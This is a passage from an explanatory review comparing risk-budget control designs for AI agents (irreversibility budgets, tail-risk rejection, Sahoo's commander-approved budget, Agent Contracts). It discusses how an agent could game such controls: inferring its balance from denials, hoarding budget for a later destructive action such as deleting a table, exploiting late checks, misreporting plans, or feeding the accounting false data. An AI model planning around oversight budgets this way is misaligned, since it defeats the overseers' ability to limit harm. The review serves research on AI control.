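Every charge exceeded 5,500, so a budget of 8,000 covered only one charged action. Updating a record first left too little budget to delete a table, for which the charge was about 6,400. An agent that planned ahead could therefore skip a modest change to keep enough budget for a destructive one, even though the charges reflect severity. The replayed models could not do this because their proposals were already fixed.

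In a separate live test, three models proposed actions on a real database. At a low budget the runtime prevented any loss, but the models differed in how many more actions that counted against the budget they proposed after a denial. An agent can infer something about its balance from a denial even if the runtime never displays the balance, so it could learn to plan around the budget.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds the accumulated cost to the state its system uses to assess each step. Before a step, the system samples 200 possible outcomes and takes a weighted average of the costliest 5 percent or so. If this average exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the action and has the agent propose another. After several failed attempts, it gives a safe standard response and stops.

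Written rules and a second language model together set how much of the risk budget each action uses. By the rules alone, a low-risk action that only reads data uses 0.4, while an irreversible action in the highest risk class uses at least 26.4. The standard budget is 20, so on those figures the irreversible action would exceed even an unspent budget, and the budget would in effect cap each action as well as the total.

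Under the same rules, a high-risk network action inside the organization uses 10.8 of the risk budget. After 24 low-risk reads, only 10.4 remains, so the agent can no longer take the action. An agent that is going to take this action therefore does better to act early than to continue harmless work while it waits for a better opportunity.

On a benchmark where attackers try to redirect the agent, attacks succeeded 45 percent of the time on average across four models with the budget constraint in place, and 86 percent of the time when Pan and colleagues removed it. This is good evidence that the constraint blocks harmful steps. It doesn't show whether agents adapt to their remaining budget, and agents within budget received the same instructions as agents without the system.

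### Agents that know their balance

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a military proposal that predates Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's, gives the agent more of the accounting to do. It scores each tool call from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible). The agent keeps the running total itself and must show its commander its planned actions and how much of the budget they will use. The commander sets the budget and can replenish it. Once the total reaches the budget, the agent must stop and ask for authorization.

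This agent has all the information it needs to save its budget for later. But the commander might notice that it plans to do little now and something highly irreversible later. The other designs make no provision for this. The display helps only if the agent reports its plans accurately and the commander has time to study them. The check also comes slightly late, so an agent that has used 4.9 of its 5 units could still take an action that scores 1. Sahoo illustrates the scheme with a scenario worked out on paper, in which eight surveillance drones have 5 units each but a group limit of 25. A drone that saves its units may be unable to use them later because the others have used up the group's budget.

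*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) sets budgets for tokens, tool calls, time and money instead of harm. Agents can check their balances at any point and receive updates in their instructions. A separate monitor stops them if they exceed their budgets. When an agent finishes its task, its unused budget returns to a common pool, so it can save for a later step of that task but not for its next task.

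In one of Ye and Tan's tests, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it, because the system counts a call's tokens only after the call ends. An overrun like this is tolerable when the budget limits computing costs, but it wouldn't be if the budget limited harm.

An agent that isn't told how much of its budget remains may hardly respond to the budget. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that a standard agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.8 searches with a budget of 30 tool calls and 14.2 with a budget of 100. Agents that tracked their budgets adapted their search strategies accordingly. Searches are harmless in themselves, and newer models may behave differently, but the result suggests that showing agents their remaining risk budget would help them spend it well and also make it easier for them to learn to hoard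 it.

### What these designs do about saving

None of these papers tests whether an agent saves a risk allowance for a more valuable action later. The table gives the conditions that would make it possible.

| Design | Who holds the balance | Who sets the charge | Does the agent see the balance? | Can it gain by saving? | Tested on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irreversibility budget | Runtime | Tool specifications and a pricing service | Not in the simulation | Within a window, but less if others share the account | Simulated purchases |
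| Progressive risk vesting | Governor | Governor, from risk estimates | Not necessarily | Yes, until the episode ends | Synthetic calculations |
| Chen's insurance scheme | Runtime | Runtime, from estimated losses | It can learn from denials | Yes, while the same budget applies | Replayed and live proposals on a database |
| Tail-risk-aware safety | Safety system | Rules and a second language model | Not in its instructions while within budget | Yes, but harmless steps also use budget | Agent benchmarks |
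| Sahoo's military budget | Agent, within the commander's limit | Developers, with official checks | Yes | Yes, if the commander accepts the plan | A scenario on paper |
| Agent Contracts | Monitor | Measured use of resources | Yes | Within a task | Live models, without a budget for harm |

Keeping the account outside the agent is a sensible precaution, because an agent that can't change its balance or choose its own charges can't give itself more budget. An agent or an outsider might still try to feed the accounting false information, and none of the designs rules this out. Wherever the account is kept, an agent trained for long-term reward has an incentive to save its budget if holding back now makes more actions possible later.

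The features that limit saving serve other purposes. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's windows make unspent allowance expire, and the $50,000 limit on orders would prevent an agent from spending a whole day's budget on one purchase. Ye and Tan's pool takes leftover budget away from the agent that saved it. Sahoo's requirement to display plans comes closest to revealing an intention to save, though its purpose is to let commanders see where a chain of actions is heading.

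Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation would be a good place to test this. A researcher could replace the random purchasers with trained agents and announce in some runs that a more profitable but riskier purchase will become available near the end of the window. If the agents in those runs turned down ordinary purchases they accepted in other runs, they would be saving budget for the later one. Comparing a shared account with reserved shares would show whether sharing weakens the motive as much as the two-agent model predicts.

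Deployed systems offer few lessons yet. Companies already rely on credit-card limits, cloud quotas and checks before financial trades, but each caps a single known quantity. Ye and Tan compared eight widely available toolkits for building agents, including those from OpenAI, Google and Amazon. All eight offered timeouts and step limits, and most could fully limit tokens. Such limits stop an agent that is stuck in a loop, but a step that deletes a customer's records counts the same as one that reads them. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found no existing system that keeps a running account of irreversible exposure across agents, and they describe their own as a feasibility study.
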